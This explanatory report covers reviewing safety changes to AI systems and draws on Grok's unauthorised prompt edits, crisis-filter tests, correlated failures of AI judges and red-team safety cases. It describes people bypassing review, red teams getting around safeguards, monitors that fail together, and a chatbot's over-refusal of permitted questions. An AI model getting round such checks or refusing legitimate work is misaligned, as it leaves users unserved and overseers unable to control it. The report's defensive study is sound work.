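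Both documents cover placing a non-AI safety function around an AI system, which avoids much of the difficulty. For example, a neural network might run a furnace while a separate temperature sensor and a simple switch cut off the gas at 900°C. Engineers can build and test the switch fully under IEC 61508 without having to prove much about the network.

They do still need to know how often the network will rely on the switch. If D is the number of times a year that the furnace reaches the limit and p is the probability that the switch fails when needed, the expected number of dangerous events a year is roughly

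H = D × p.

With a level 2 switch, the probability p that the switch fails when needed is at most 0.01. If the network lets the furnace reach the limit once a year, there is at most one dangerous event per century. If the company then retrains the network to save fuel and the furnace starts reaching the limit every month, the rate of dangerous events, H, rises to as much as 0.12 per year, or about one every eight years, although nobody has changed the switch. Because the switch is now needed more than once a year, the standard also measures its reliability differently, in failures per hour. An impact analysis should identify these changes if somebody treats the retraining as a modification.

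The approach works best when an instrument can measure the danger, such as heat, speed or distance. It works poorly for chatbots because no simple sensor can detect whether a sentence about medication will help a frightened parent or harm a child. The safeguard usually has to be another AI model, whose reliability is also hard to prove.

### The regimes compared

Binding law comes first in the table, followed by the voluntary documents.

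| Rule | Whom it binds | Trigger | What to test | Who checks | Does it cover an added safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding law** | | | | | |
| US process safety, 29 CFR 1910.119(l) | Employers with large amounts of dangerous chemicals | Any change except a replacement in kind | No set test; review before startup for larger changes | Employer; OSHA inspects | Yes, even a temporary one |
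| FDA rules on device changes | Device manufacturers | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The change, by verification and validation as appropriate | Manufacturer, plus the FDA for significant changes | Yes; a control for a serious hazard usually needs a new application unless an authorised plan covers it |
| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle manufacturers in countries that apply it | Any software update | The update, by verification and validation | Manufacturer; authority for approved systems | Yes, if it is software |
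| US federal vehicle law | Vehicle manufacturers | First sale; later, a safety defect | Compliance with federal standards | Manufacturer; NHTSA afterwards | No approval before release |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers, and others who substantially modify a system | Market entry; substantial modification | The system, against thresholds set beforehand | Provider or notified body | If present at launch, if substantial, or if itself high-risk |
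| EU AI Act, ban on sexual abuse imagery | Providers of systems that could foreseeably produce it | Market entry; reports of misuse | No set test, but safeguards must demonstrably work | Authorities | Yes |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Developers of the largest models | Model reaches the Act's threshold | The model, including adversarial tests | Developer; AI Office | Indirectly, as a way to reduce risk |
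| California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | New or substantially modified model | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Developer; the state enforces | Rarely on its own |
| **Voluntary** | | | | | |
| EU code of practice | Signatories | Release; major change in risk | Whether safeguards work and resist attack | Developer; AI Office | Yes, as part of the whole set |
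| Developers' frameworks | The company itself | Release of a model with dangerous capabilities | Whether safeguards suffice | Company leaders | Mostly at release |
| IEC 61508 | Companies that adopt it | Any modification of a safety system | Everything that the impact analysis shows the change affects | Assessor whose independence rises with the risk | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and draft TS 22440 | Nobody, unless a contract cites them | Use of AI in or near a safety function | Depends on the class of AI | No certification against TR 5469 | Yes, including safeguards without AI |

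## Deciding how much review a change needs, including in an emergency

Most laws and standards leave an organisation to decide how closely to check a small change, such as one new line in a prompt. If every change needed a full review, people would soon bypass it. Leaving the choice to the change's author is worse, since someone who thinks a change is harmless will also think it needs no review. A short procedure for sorting changes by how much review they need helps with both problems, as long as someone other than the author confirms the result.

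### Sorting changes

The author writes down the exact change, with the old version beside the new one, and answers four questions.

1. **What is the worst credible harm?** "Credible" means that it could happen without a string of unlikely coincidences. The author should consider what happens if the change has no effect, if it acts when it shouldn't, and if it works as intended on an unusual user.
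2. **Can anyone undo the harm?** This is a different question from whether anyone can undo the change.
3. **How many people could it affect before someone notices?**
4. **Does it touch an existing safeguard?** It may do so indirectly, for example by changing the order in which two filters run.

A rough estimate of the number of people affected is

N = r × s × t,

where r is the number of uses per day, s is the share of uses in which the change matters, and t is the number of days before someone notices a fault. Suppose a chatbot has 50,000 conversations a day and 1 in 500 is with a person in crisis. A fault in how it handles them that goes unnoticed for three days affects 300 people. The detection time t is usually the hardest of these to guess. Users report gibberish within the hour, but a filter that has silently stopped working may produce no complaints for weeks.

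A change needs full review if the worst credible harm is more than an annoyance or a small loss, if nobody could undo the harm, if it could affect more than a set number of people (say 10,000), or if it alters what an existing safeguard does. Everything else gets a peer check. One condition is enough to require full review because, if the answers were averaged, a fault that could kill someone but was likely to affect few people would get only a light check.

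If the author and the colleague disagree about an answer, or neither knows it, the change goes to full review. They should also assess related edits as a group, since ten individually harmless edits to a prompt can add up to a very different prompt.

None of this replaces legal duties. A medical device maker may need FDA clearance for a change no matter how its own staff classify it, though a predetermined change control plan lets it settle some of those classifications with the FDA in advance.

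### Three levels of review

| | Peer check | Full review | Expedited review |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use it | No answer calls for full review | At least one answer calls for full review | The same, but the system is harming people now and neither stopping nor narrowing it is enough |
| Who decides | A colleague who knows the system and did not write the change | People from the relevant disciplines, then a manager senior enough for the risk | A second person on call, with authority to refuse |
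| Before release | Read the exact change and try a few examples | Written requirement, hazard analysis, tests against thresholds set beforehand, regression test, release and rollback plans | Minimal test, rollback plan, expiry date |
| After release | Keep the record | Check the change in service | Complete a full review before the expiry date |
| Typical time | Minutes | Days or weeks | An hour or two |

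A peer check counts as a light form of formal review only if the colleague can refuse the change and records the decision. Expedited review is for changes that need full review but can't wait for it, not for medium-risk changes.

A shop's chatbot has a filter that blocks some requests and then displays "I am unable to assist with that." A designer wants to change the message to "Sorry, I can't help with that here." The software displays this fixed text after the filter has made its decision, so the new wording can't change what the filter blocks. It is enough for a colleague to check that the message displays properly and that the designer hasn't deleted anything users need, such as a phone number. If the message were an instruction in the model's prompt, the same edit would need full review, because rewording it might change how often the model refuses.

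A new crisis filter needs full review from the start, and the reviewers should include a clinician. Suppose the filter looks for messages from people who may be considering suicide and replaces the chatbot's reply with a helpline number. It could cut off someone who had just begun to talk, or give a number that doesn't work in their country. An older filter that blocks any mention of suicide methods might also run first, so that some of the most urgent messages never reach the new one. A busy team might still approve the filter without full review because a helpline number is hard to object to.

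In the last example, a robotaxi brakes hard when its software predicts a collision within two seconds. After a near miss with a cyclist, an engineer wants to raise the threshold to three. The edit changes only one digit, but it affects a safeguard across the whole fleet, and more frequent hard braking could cause the car behind to hit the taxi. The change needs full review, including simulation and track tests. In the meantime, the company can keep its cars off the road where the near miss happened.

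### When danger is live

When a system is already harming people, its operators can stop it, narrow its use or patch it.

Stopping the system is a great help because nobody needs to know the cause of the problem first. But everyone then loses the service, including people who depend on it, and some machines are dangerous to stop suddenly.

The case of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, shows how a slow shutdown can prolong harm. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code behind Grok, and it began to post antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's account. Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate, but the update had been live for 16 hours by the time they disabled the chatbot. They therefore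 disabled it at about 3 pm, at least three hours after noticing the posts.

Diagnosing a fault takes time, and the first explanation may be incomplete. On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Later that week xAI reported that the update had brought back outdated instructions. Staff had found the harmful lines by experiment, including by removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. Someone writing a patch based on Musk's explanation might have added a line telling Grok to resist its users and left the old instructions in place. It's safer to authorize the person on duty to stop the system before anyone has explained the fault.

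Narrowing means switching off one function, place or group of users and leaving the rest running. It disrupts service less than stopping everything, but the operators have to know roughly where the danger is. In July 2026, a security researcher reported that the coding agent Grok Build was uploading far more of its customers' code than it needed. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the uploads appeared to stop soon afterwards without users updating anything, which suggests that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had changed something at its own end. A remote switch like this is quick and leaves the rest of the product working, but it could not undo the earlier uploads, so customers whose files contained passwords or access keys might still have to replace those credentials.

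A restriction can also limit the wrong thing. The British lawmaker Jess Asato is suing xAI over sexualised images that users made of her with Grok. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), her lawyers allege that from about 9 January the company moved a "spicy mode" behind a paid subscription. If so, fewer people could use it, but an image made by a paying customer is no less harmful to the person in it. Reuters tested Grok in early February, after xAI had introduced new curbs, and it still produced sexualised images of people even when warned that they did not consent, according to Newswav's *British lawmaker sues Musk's xAI over sexualized Grok images*. Whoever imposes a restriction should immediately try the requests it is supposed to block.

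Patching means adding or changing a safeguard while the system runs. It may be the only choice if people can't do without the system, and a good patch removes the danger without taking anything away from users. But patching is also the choice most likely to cause new harm, because it introduces new behaviour before anyone has tested it properly. If the problem began with a recent change, rolling back to the last known good version is usually better than patching.

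Suppose a chatbot gives h harmful answers a day. A hurried patch would prevent a share f of them but cause g new ones that are equally bad. Releasing it now does more good than harm only if

g < f × h.

If an AI system gives ten harmful answers a day and a patch prevents 60% of them, the patch helps as long as it causes fewer than six new ones a day. But if the company first switches off medical questions, and this cuts the harmful answers to one every two days, the same patch prevents only 0.3 a day. Even a small fault in the patch could then cause more harm than the patch prevents. Stopping or restricting the system first therefore often removes the reason to hurry the patch. Even a hurried patch needs some testing, because in a real emergency nobody knows what share of harmful answers it will prevent or how many new ones it will cause.

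### What an expedited review still needs

A second person who didn't write the patch must review it and be able to refuse it, so a reviewer has to be on call at night and at weekends. If no reviewer can be reached, the engineer on duty can still act alone to stop the system or limit what it does.

A minimal test for a chatbot could use 20 conversations like those that caused the harm, 50 ordinary ones and 20 that the existing filters should block. The tester decides what counts as a pass before running it. A test this small can't establish a low miss rate, but it will often show that a patch does nothing, blocks nearly everyone or has disabled another filter.

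A **rollback plan** names the person who will withdraw the patch, how they will do it, and the warning signs that would prompt them to. They should try the method once before release. Removing the patch brings back the original danger, so the plan should normally end with the system stopped or limited in scope, rather than just unpatched.

A safety measure added in an emergency, before full review, should have an expiry date. Two weeks is reasonable if a full review takes ten days. The date belongs in the system's settings, where software can act on it.

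The team also has to decide what happens if nobody has reviewed the patch by that date. Switching off the function that the patch protects is a better default than switching off the patch, which brings the danger back, or sending a reminder, which people can ignore, leaving the patch in place permanently. For example, if nobody has reviewed the emergency filter on medical questions within two weeks, the chatbot stops answering medical questions. The people who want the function back then have a reason to get the review done. An extension should need a written reason and approval from someone more senior than whoever approved the patch, and a second extension should be very hard to get.

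An emergency patch still needs a full review afterwards, and the reviewers must be free to reject it even though it is already live. This is harder than rejecting a proposal, because a few weeks without problems make a patch look proven, as two months of normal running did for the bypass pipe at Flixborough. The reviewers should also decide what to delete. The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* notes that the published code still contained disabled remnants of the upload function. Disabled code does no harm while it stays disabled, but the July 2025 posts came from outdated instructions that a later update had brought back into use.

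Managers should count how often each team uses the expedited route. If a team labels a third of its changes as emergencies, either the full review is too slow or the team is using the label for changes that aren't urgent.

### Grok's prompt changes of February and May 2025

Five months before the antisemitic posts, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, its standing instructions: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed a change "that they thought would help without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

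Under the sorting procedure, this line would have gone to full review because it made a chatbot discard a whole class of evidence for every user. Even a peer check would probably have caught it, since anyone who reads the sentence can see the problem.

Babuschkin said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He also argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI let users see its prompts. He has a point, since the public found the fault and the company fixed it. But users could find it only after it had gone live, and they noticed it because it was obvious and in plain English. Almost everyone would have missed the problem with a line that slightly raised the miss rate for messages about self-harm.

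The next unapproved change came at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat printed, xAI said that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of the company's policies. xAI did not describe this change as an attempt to help, as it had the February one, or as a safety measure. The change is relevant here because xAI also admitted that someone had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompt changes. The company did not name the person or explain how they had done it.

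xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The company did publish the prompts, but not completely. In July 2025 it blamed the antisemitic posts partly on a line telling Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line was missing from the history of the published prompts. He called xAI's practice of updating them by hand inadequate and suggested publishing new prompts automatically when they go live. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, dates the last update to December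 2025. The prompts were still on xAI's GitHub page in September 2026. By then the company had released Grok 4.6, according to Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With Focus On Agentic AI*, so unless the updates have resumed, the published text is out of date. Even so, xAI has disclosed more than most of its competitors, since Anthropic is the only other company of the nine in the index that publishes the prompts of its deployed models.

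There is much less evidence about the extra checks and the monitoring team. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, from August 2026, mentions that xAI introduced both, but gives no source. xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey about its safety practices, and the institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

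The events of July 2025 are not encouraging either, since they came less than two months after the promises. The fault came from an update to other code that fed instructions to Grok, so a check that covered only prompt edits would have missed it. The update went live late in the evening, and xAI says its staff noticed the posts the next morning. If a team was watching that night, either it missed the posts or its warning did not lead to a quick stop.

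### Making review hard to bypass

xAI had a review process for prompt changes by May 2025, but a change that month still reached the public without going through it. A written rule depends on everyone remembering it, agreeing that it applies to them and choosing to obey. It doesn't stop someone acting in bad faith, or a helpful employee at 3 am who is sure the fix is right. If one person's account can change the live prompt, nothing enforces the rule. Software can enforce it by refusing any change that lacks approval.

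Programmers usually keep their work in a version control system, which stores every past version of each file. A branch is one line of versions, and the live product normally comes from a single branch. When an administrator protects that branch, the server rejects direct edits and accepts a proposed change only after it passes the required tests and the required people approve it. A prompt is a text file, so a team can protect it the same way.

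With two-person approval, the author must not count as one of the approvers, and any edit after approval should cancel it. Otherwise someone could get a harmless version approved and then change it. Administrators, who have the most power to do damage, may also be exempt from review. On GitHub, the ordinary branch protection rules do not apply to them unless someone selects an option that removes the exemption.

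Protecting the branch also achieves little if there is another way to change the live system. Many products store the prompt in a database or on a settings page, where an engineer can edit it directly without changing the approved file. The company can prevent this by removing everyone's permission to edit the live prompt and giving it to a release program that accepts only approved versions. A second program can compare the text the model actually receives with the approved text every few minutes and raise an alarm if they differ. That comparison would probably have caught the July instructions too, because it covers the assembled text, whichever piece of code supplied it.

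Every change should also be recorded in a log that the change's author cannot edit. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* recommends recording the versions of a prompt, the reasons for each change, where it was used and who helped approve it. The entry should also include the test results and, for an interim measure, the expiry date. A log makes the cause of a problem faster to find, though it doesn't prevent bad changes. It is also a far better source than the chatbot, because a model's account of its own prompt's history isn't evidence unless the model has access to the records. In May 2025, for example, Grok generated a reply to a user saying that a "rogue employee" had altered its prompt.

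In an emergency, it is safest to let any one person on duty stop the system or switch off a function. Adding an instruction, loosening a filter or switching the function back on should take two people. Some companies also keep an emergency account that can skip the normal approval. Using it should alert several people at once, and the access should end within hours.

Two people can still conspire, and a tired colleague can approve a change without reading it. A developer who works alone has no second person. They could ask someone outside the organisation to check serious changes, or set the release program to wait a day before publishing anything that isn't urgent, so that they at least reread the change after a night's sleep.

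## Stating what the safeguard must do and how it could cause harm

Nobody can test an intention such as "stop it giving dangerous advice", because two people can disagree about whether the same answer is dangerous. For a full review, whoever writes a safeguard has to specify what should trigger it, what it should do, and how often it is allowed to fail.

Suppose a company runs a health chatbot that has 50,000 conversations a day, and in about 100 of them the user may be considering suicide. The company wants a crisis filter, and someone writes this requirement:

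> The chatbot should respond appropriately to users in crisis.

Almost any behaviour could satisfy the sentence because it doesn't define a crisis or limit the number of failures, and "appropriately" could mean giving a helpline number or refusing. A NASA checklist for requirements rules out ambiguous terms such as "as appropriate".

A better version looks like this.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
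| Triggering condition | In any message, the user says or hints that they are thinking about suicide or have hurt themselves, whatever else the message contains |
| Required action | Show a banner with a crisis line that works in the user's country, keep it on screen until the conversation ends, and let the chatbot go on answering |
| Time limit | Within two seconds of the message, and before any of the reply appears |
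| Tolerated miss rate | At most 2% of such conversations, both overall and among those in which the user names a method |
| Tolerated false alarm rate | At most 5% of other conversations |
| Operating conditions | Typed English or Spanish, in the company's own app and website, at up to twice the usual traffic |
| Assumptions | The crisis line answers day and night, the app knows the user's country, and no other filter ends the conversation first |
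| If the filter breaks | Show the banner with every reply until it works again |

Chemical engineers write down much the same things. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), known as IEC 61511, adapts IEC 61508 to the process industries. According to Chola MS Risk Services' *Safety Requirement Specification*, the requirement for an automatic shutdown should include the safe state, the response time, how often the plant is likely to need the shutdown, and how often it may trip for no reason. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) adds that the response has to fit within the process safety time, roughly the time between something going wrong and the accident. For a chatbot, that may be only the time the user takes to read the reply, so the banner has to come first.

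### Triggers and operating conditions

The words "whatever else the message contains" matter because a real crisis filter failed when a message included additional information. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public, can show a banner that links to a suicide helpline. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 runs when the patient reported only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal lab results.

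In a wider set of 14 suicide scenarios, the banner appeared for only four. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did, so it tended to miss the more urgent cases. A tester who tried only the pills scenario without lab results would have recorded a perfect score.

The researchers used written scenarios and a prompt that required one of four levels of urgency, so real users may have seen the banner more or less often. OpenAI said in its response that it continuously updates the model, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns*. An update might fix this fault, but it might also create a similar one elsewhere.

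The company also has to specify which crises trigger the filter. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) sorts crises into suicidal thoughts, self-harm, anxiety crises, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. The filter here covers only suicidal thoughts and self-harm. That choice is defensible, but the company should write it down, or one tester will fail the filter for ignoring a panic attack while another passes it. All five models in the study handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly, so the requirement should include examples of both hints and plain statements.

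Operating conditions matter because the same model can behave very differently in another product. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 suicide-related questions to five models, 100 times each, both through the companies' own apps and through the APIs that other developers use to build the models into their products. For the riskiest questions, 4.6% of replies in the apps were direct answers, compared with 24.8% through the APIs. The API tests used no system prompt, so a product with good instructions would probably do better. Still, if the health company licenses its chatbot to a clinic, it can't assume that the clinic's version has a working crisis filter just because its own app does.

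### Choosing the tolerated rates

The filter's looser setting misses 5% of crises and has a false alarm rate of 1%, so each day it misses 5 people in crisis and shows about 500 unneeded banners. Its stricter setting misses 2% and has a false alarm rate of 5%, so each day it misses 2 people and shows about 2,500 unneeded banners.

The stricter setting reaches three more people a day but shows 2,000 more unneeded banners. It is the better choice if missing one person is worse than showing about 670 unneeded banners. That is a judgement for clinicians, and most would probably accept the trade, since an unneeded banner takes up a second or two of a user's attention.

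If the filter ended the conversation instead, each false alarm would deny somebody an answer about their health, and the looser setting might be better. A team that changes the required action therefore has to choose the rates again.

Often nobody has good data at this stage. NASA advises writing down a best estimate and marking it "To Be Resolved", with the reasoning behind it, the name of the person responsible for replacing the estimate and a deadline for doing so. A guessed limit of 2% is more useful than no limit because a tester can check whether the filter exceeds it.

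### A hazard analysis of the crisis filter

A filter can meet its requirement and still cause harm of its own, as the liners at Fermi 1 did, so the team also needs a hazard analysis. One suitable method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that most accidents in software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and poor control rather than a broken part.

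The *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson and John Thomas published in 2018, lists four ways a control system's action can be unsafe. The system fails to take the action, takes it when it is dangerous, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too short or too long a time. The handbook's example is an aircraft's automatic brakes. Pilots need them after landing, but braking during a normal takeoff could cause a crash.

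Safeguards added later often have two more problems: they conflict with existing rules, and people come to rely on them. This table covers all six problems for the crisis filter.

| What goes wrong | Possible cause | Effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't act | The user pastes in lab results, or hints without using the word "suicide" | Someone in danger gets an ordinary answer and no helpline | Have clinicians write crisis messages in several versions (direct and indirect, with and without lab results) and compare the miss rates |
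| It acts when it shouldn't | The filter reacts to the word "overdose" | A parent whose child has swallowed tablets sees a suicide helpline; other users learn to ignore the banner | Send harmless messages, and messages about other emergencies, that contain the same words |
| It acts too late | The filter checks only finished replies, or slows down at busy times | The user reads a harmful answer, or leaves, before the banner appears | Time the banner at twice the usual traffic |
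| It stops too soon | The filter reads only the latest message | The user changes the subject to headaches, the banner disappears, and the chatbot discusses painkiller doses as if nothing had happened | Run long conversations that return to ordinary subjects after a mention of suicide |
| It conflicts with another rule | An older filter ends any conversation that mentions a suicide method | The people in most danger get a refusal and no helpline | Switch on every filter and send messages that should trigger more than one |
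| People rely on it | Users or staff take a missing banner to mean that there is no emergency | A worried relative doesn't call for help; a manager stops paying someone to read a sample of conversations | Ask trial users what a missing banner means to them; check which other precautions the company has dropped since release |

The team should use the results to revise the requirement. The parent in the second row needs to call a poison centre, and a suicide banner at the top of the screen could delay that call. The team could add that the banner must never push other emergency advice off the first screen.

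The last row is the hardest to test because the failure is in how people think, and it often happens weeks after release. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that users can't learn when to trust a filter that acts inconsistently. But the better a consistent filter works, the more reason people have to stop checking.

A language model can draft a table like this in a minute and may well list causes that the team missed, but somebody still has to check the draft. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) warns that models left without guardrails cite standards that don't exist and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". The model also won't account for the company's older filter unless someone includes it in the prompt.

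### Why a second filter may add little

An obvious response to the first row is to add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. The more messages both filters miss, the less the second one helps.

Suppose each filter misses 10% of crises. If their misses are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Now suppose that a fifth of each filter's misses have a common cause, for example because the developers trained both on data in which hardly anyone pasted in lab results. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor, β. If p is the miss rate of each filter, the rate at which both miss is approximately

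J = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

The common cause makes both filters miss 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of crises. Each filter also misses another 8% for separate reasons, and by chance both miss the same crisis this way in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of cases. Together the filters miss about 2.6% of crises, more than two and a half times the 1% the team would expect if it assumed the filters failed independently.

A third filter with the same weakness would only lower the joint miss rate to about 2.05%, because all three would still miss the same 2%. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered AI safeguards, includes a general proof that extra layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below the probability of the common cause.

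For two AI filters, a β of one fifth may be optimistic. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on 560 actions that a software agent should not be allowed to take, such as deleting a production database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have been missed by both judges, but the actual figure was 5.2%. In the formula above, that corresponds to a β of nearly a half.

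Yang also paired one of those judges with a list of fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than the second judge did, but the rules and the judge together missed only 1.3%. Adding a weaker filter of a different kind therefore helped much more than adding the second judge. Yang then added more rules, which cut the rule list's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a set of three judges would have missed.

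These results have limits. Yang couldn't establish whether the judges shared a weakness or some cases were hard for any model. Nobody was trying to get around the rules, and the rules missed 52.9% of a set of cases from an area they weren't written for.

Other research suggests that AI filters often fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same developer or were individually more accurate. Upgrading both filters to better models could therefore lower p while raising β. Retraining the same model from a different random start doesn't help much either, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar problem in software written by people. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs written independently failed on the same inputs far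 more often than chance would predict.

The second safeguard should therefore work differently from the first. For the health chatbot, it could be a word list or a "Get help now" link always on the screen. The link helps only people who press it, but it doesn't have to detect a crisis, so it can't fail for the same reason as the filter. If the team chooses a second AI model, the team should run both filters on the same test messages and count how many both miss, instead of multiplying their miss rates.

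### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The crisis filter mostly protects people who aren't trying to defeat it. Other safeguards have to stop people who deliberately seek dangerous help, for instance with a cyberattack. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends five steps to the companies that develop the most advanced models:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns each line of its usage policy into something the safeguards must achieve, and names the kinds of attacker and the assumptions it has in mind.
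2. **Write a safeguards plan.** This covers measures that stop users from getting harmful output, measures that keep dangerous people off the system, and measures that keep the others effective over time.
3. **Document the evidence.** It can come from people who try to defeat the safeguards, from fixed sets of test questions or from automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of it or assess what the developer gathered.
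4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New ways around safeguards keep appearing.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification and ideally lets outsiders criticise it.

The steps are sensible, but they don't say how well a safeguard must perform. In the Institute's example, a policy against cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards "must prevent" users from carrying them out. By the standard applied to the crisis filter, that requirement is incomplete because it doesn't set a tolerated failure rate. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this problem with a worked example of a safety case that links test results to a decision about release.

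### From test results to a release decision

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that must show that its AI assistant adds less than some threshold T to the expected harm from misuse. The harm could be measured in deaths or money lost per year.

Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. The developer then pays a red team to get around its safeguards and obtain useful answers to these requests, and records how long this takes. The red team's members earn more if they succeed, and they hold no shares in the company, since someone who profits from a release has a reason not to try very hard.

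The developer adds the time needed to get around the safeguards to the time the crime would take without them. Suppose an amateur would need 100 hours with an unprotected assistant, and getting around the safeguards takes another 200. The crime would then take 300 hours, and experts estimate how many people would be willing to spend that long.

The added harm, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is then

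U = a × D × (p₁ − p₀),

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p₀ is the chance of success without the assistant and p₁ is the chance with it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 50 attempts a year, each success costs $20 million, and 1% succeed without the assistant. An unprotected assistant raises the success rate to 10%, so U is $90 million a year. Safeguards bring the rate down to 2%, so U is $10 million. If T is $15 million, the developer can release the assistant with its safeguards but not without them. If the red team later finds a quicker way around the safeguards and the success rate rises to 3%, U becomes $20 million, which exceeds T, and the developer has to act.

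The imagined developer commits to acting before the risk, U, passes the threshold, T. The red team keeps working after release, and if its results suggest that U will rise above T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. They also simulated a sudden discovery that defeated every safeguard at once. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold.

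The method doesn't supply T, so the developer has to turn a phrase from its own safety framework, such as "high risk", into a number, and should do so before seeing the results. The other inputs are uncertain too. Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model and warn that if developers make every guess cautious, the evaluation may keep raising false alarms. The calculation is still better than a list of test scores with no stated connection to the decision. The field has not settled on this or any other method, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) found no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work.

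### Where this fits accidental harm poorly

The crisis filter should be judged by how often it misses an ordinary message, not by how many hours it takes to get around, because a person in crisis isn't trying to get around it. Professional red-teamers are the wrong people to write most of the test messages, because they look for unusual inputs that defeat a filter and might never think of pasting in a normal blood test.

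A month is also far too long to leave a fault in place if a single bad reply could contribute to a death. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their argument about misuse, which is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm or when the harm comes quickly.

The largest gap is that U leaves out harm from the safeguards themselves, so an assistant that refused every question would get an excellent score. GovAI recommends that developers also report how often their safeguards block harmless requests, and judge the safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model.

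For accidental harm, a team can make a simpler calculation that counts both kinds of error. Suppose the health company's clinicians decide that missing one crisis is as bad as showing 1,000 unneeded banners. The stricter setting, with 2 misses and 2,500 unneeded banners a day, then does as much harm as 4.5 missed crises a day. The looser setting does as much harm as 5.5, and having no filter does as much as 100. If the company had set its limit at 5 in advance, only the stricter setting would pass.

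Some safeguards need evidence from both ordinary messages and deliberate attempts to get around them. A person in crisis who asks a chatbot about a lethal dose may reword the question after it refuses, so the time it takes to get around the refusal matters. The company should test the two kinds of input separately and set a limit for each, because a filter can do well on one and badly on the other.

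## Measuring how often a safeguard works and how often it misfires

The health company has decided that its crisis filter may miss at most 2% of crises and act in at most 5% of other conversations. To check whether the filter stays within those limits, the company needs a reliable way to score the results and far more test messages than most people would guess, each labeled in advance with the right answer.

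### Three kinds of test case

The dangerous cases in a test set measure the miss rate. Harmless lookalikes, such as a novelist's question about how a character might overdose or a student's "this essay is killing me", show where the filter separates harmless messages from dangerous ones. A random sample of users' ordinary messages, with identifying details removed, shows how often the filter will misfire in practice.

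Lookalikes and ordinary messages each need their own false alarm rate. If a filter acts on 20% of lookalikes and 0.5% of ordinary messages, a test set with equal numbers of both gives a combined rate of about 10%, which describes neither group. Ordinary traffic also contains few real cases, so it is poorly suited to finding misses. At the health company, 1 conversation in 500 involves a crisis, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about two.

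A model can rank first when tested only on questions it should refuse and last when tested only on questions it should answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 542 biology questions to 52 language models. Experts had written 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer, many of them on subjects close to the boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous questions, the most of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the permitted ones, the fewest of any model. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the dangerous questions and answered nearly all the permitted ones.

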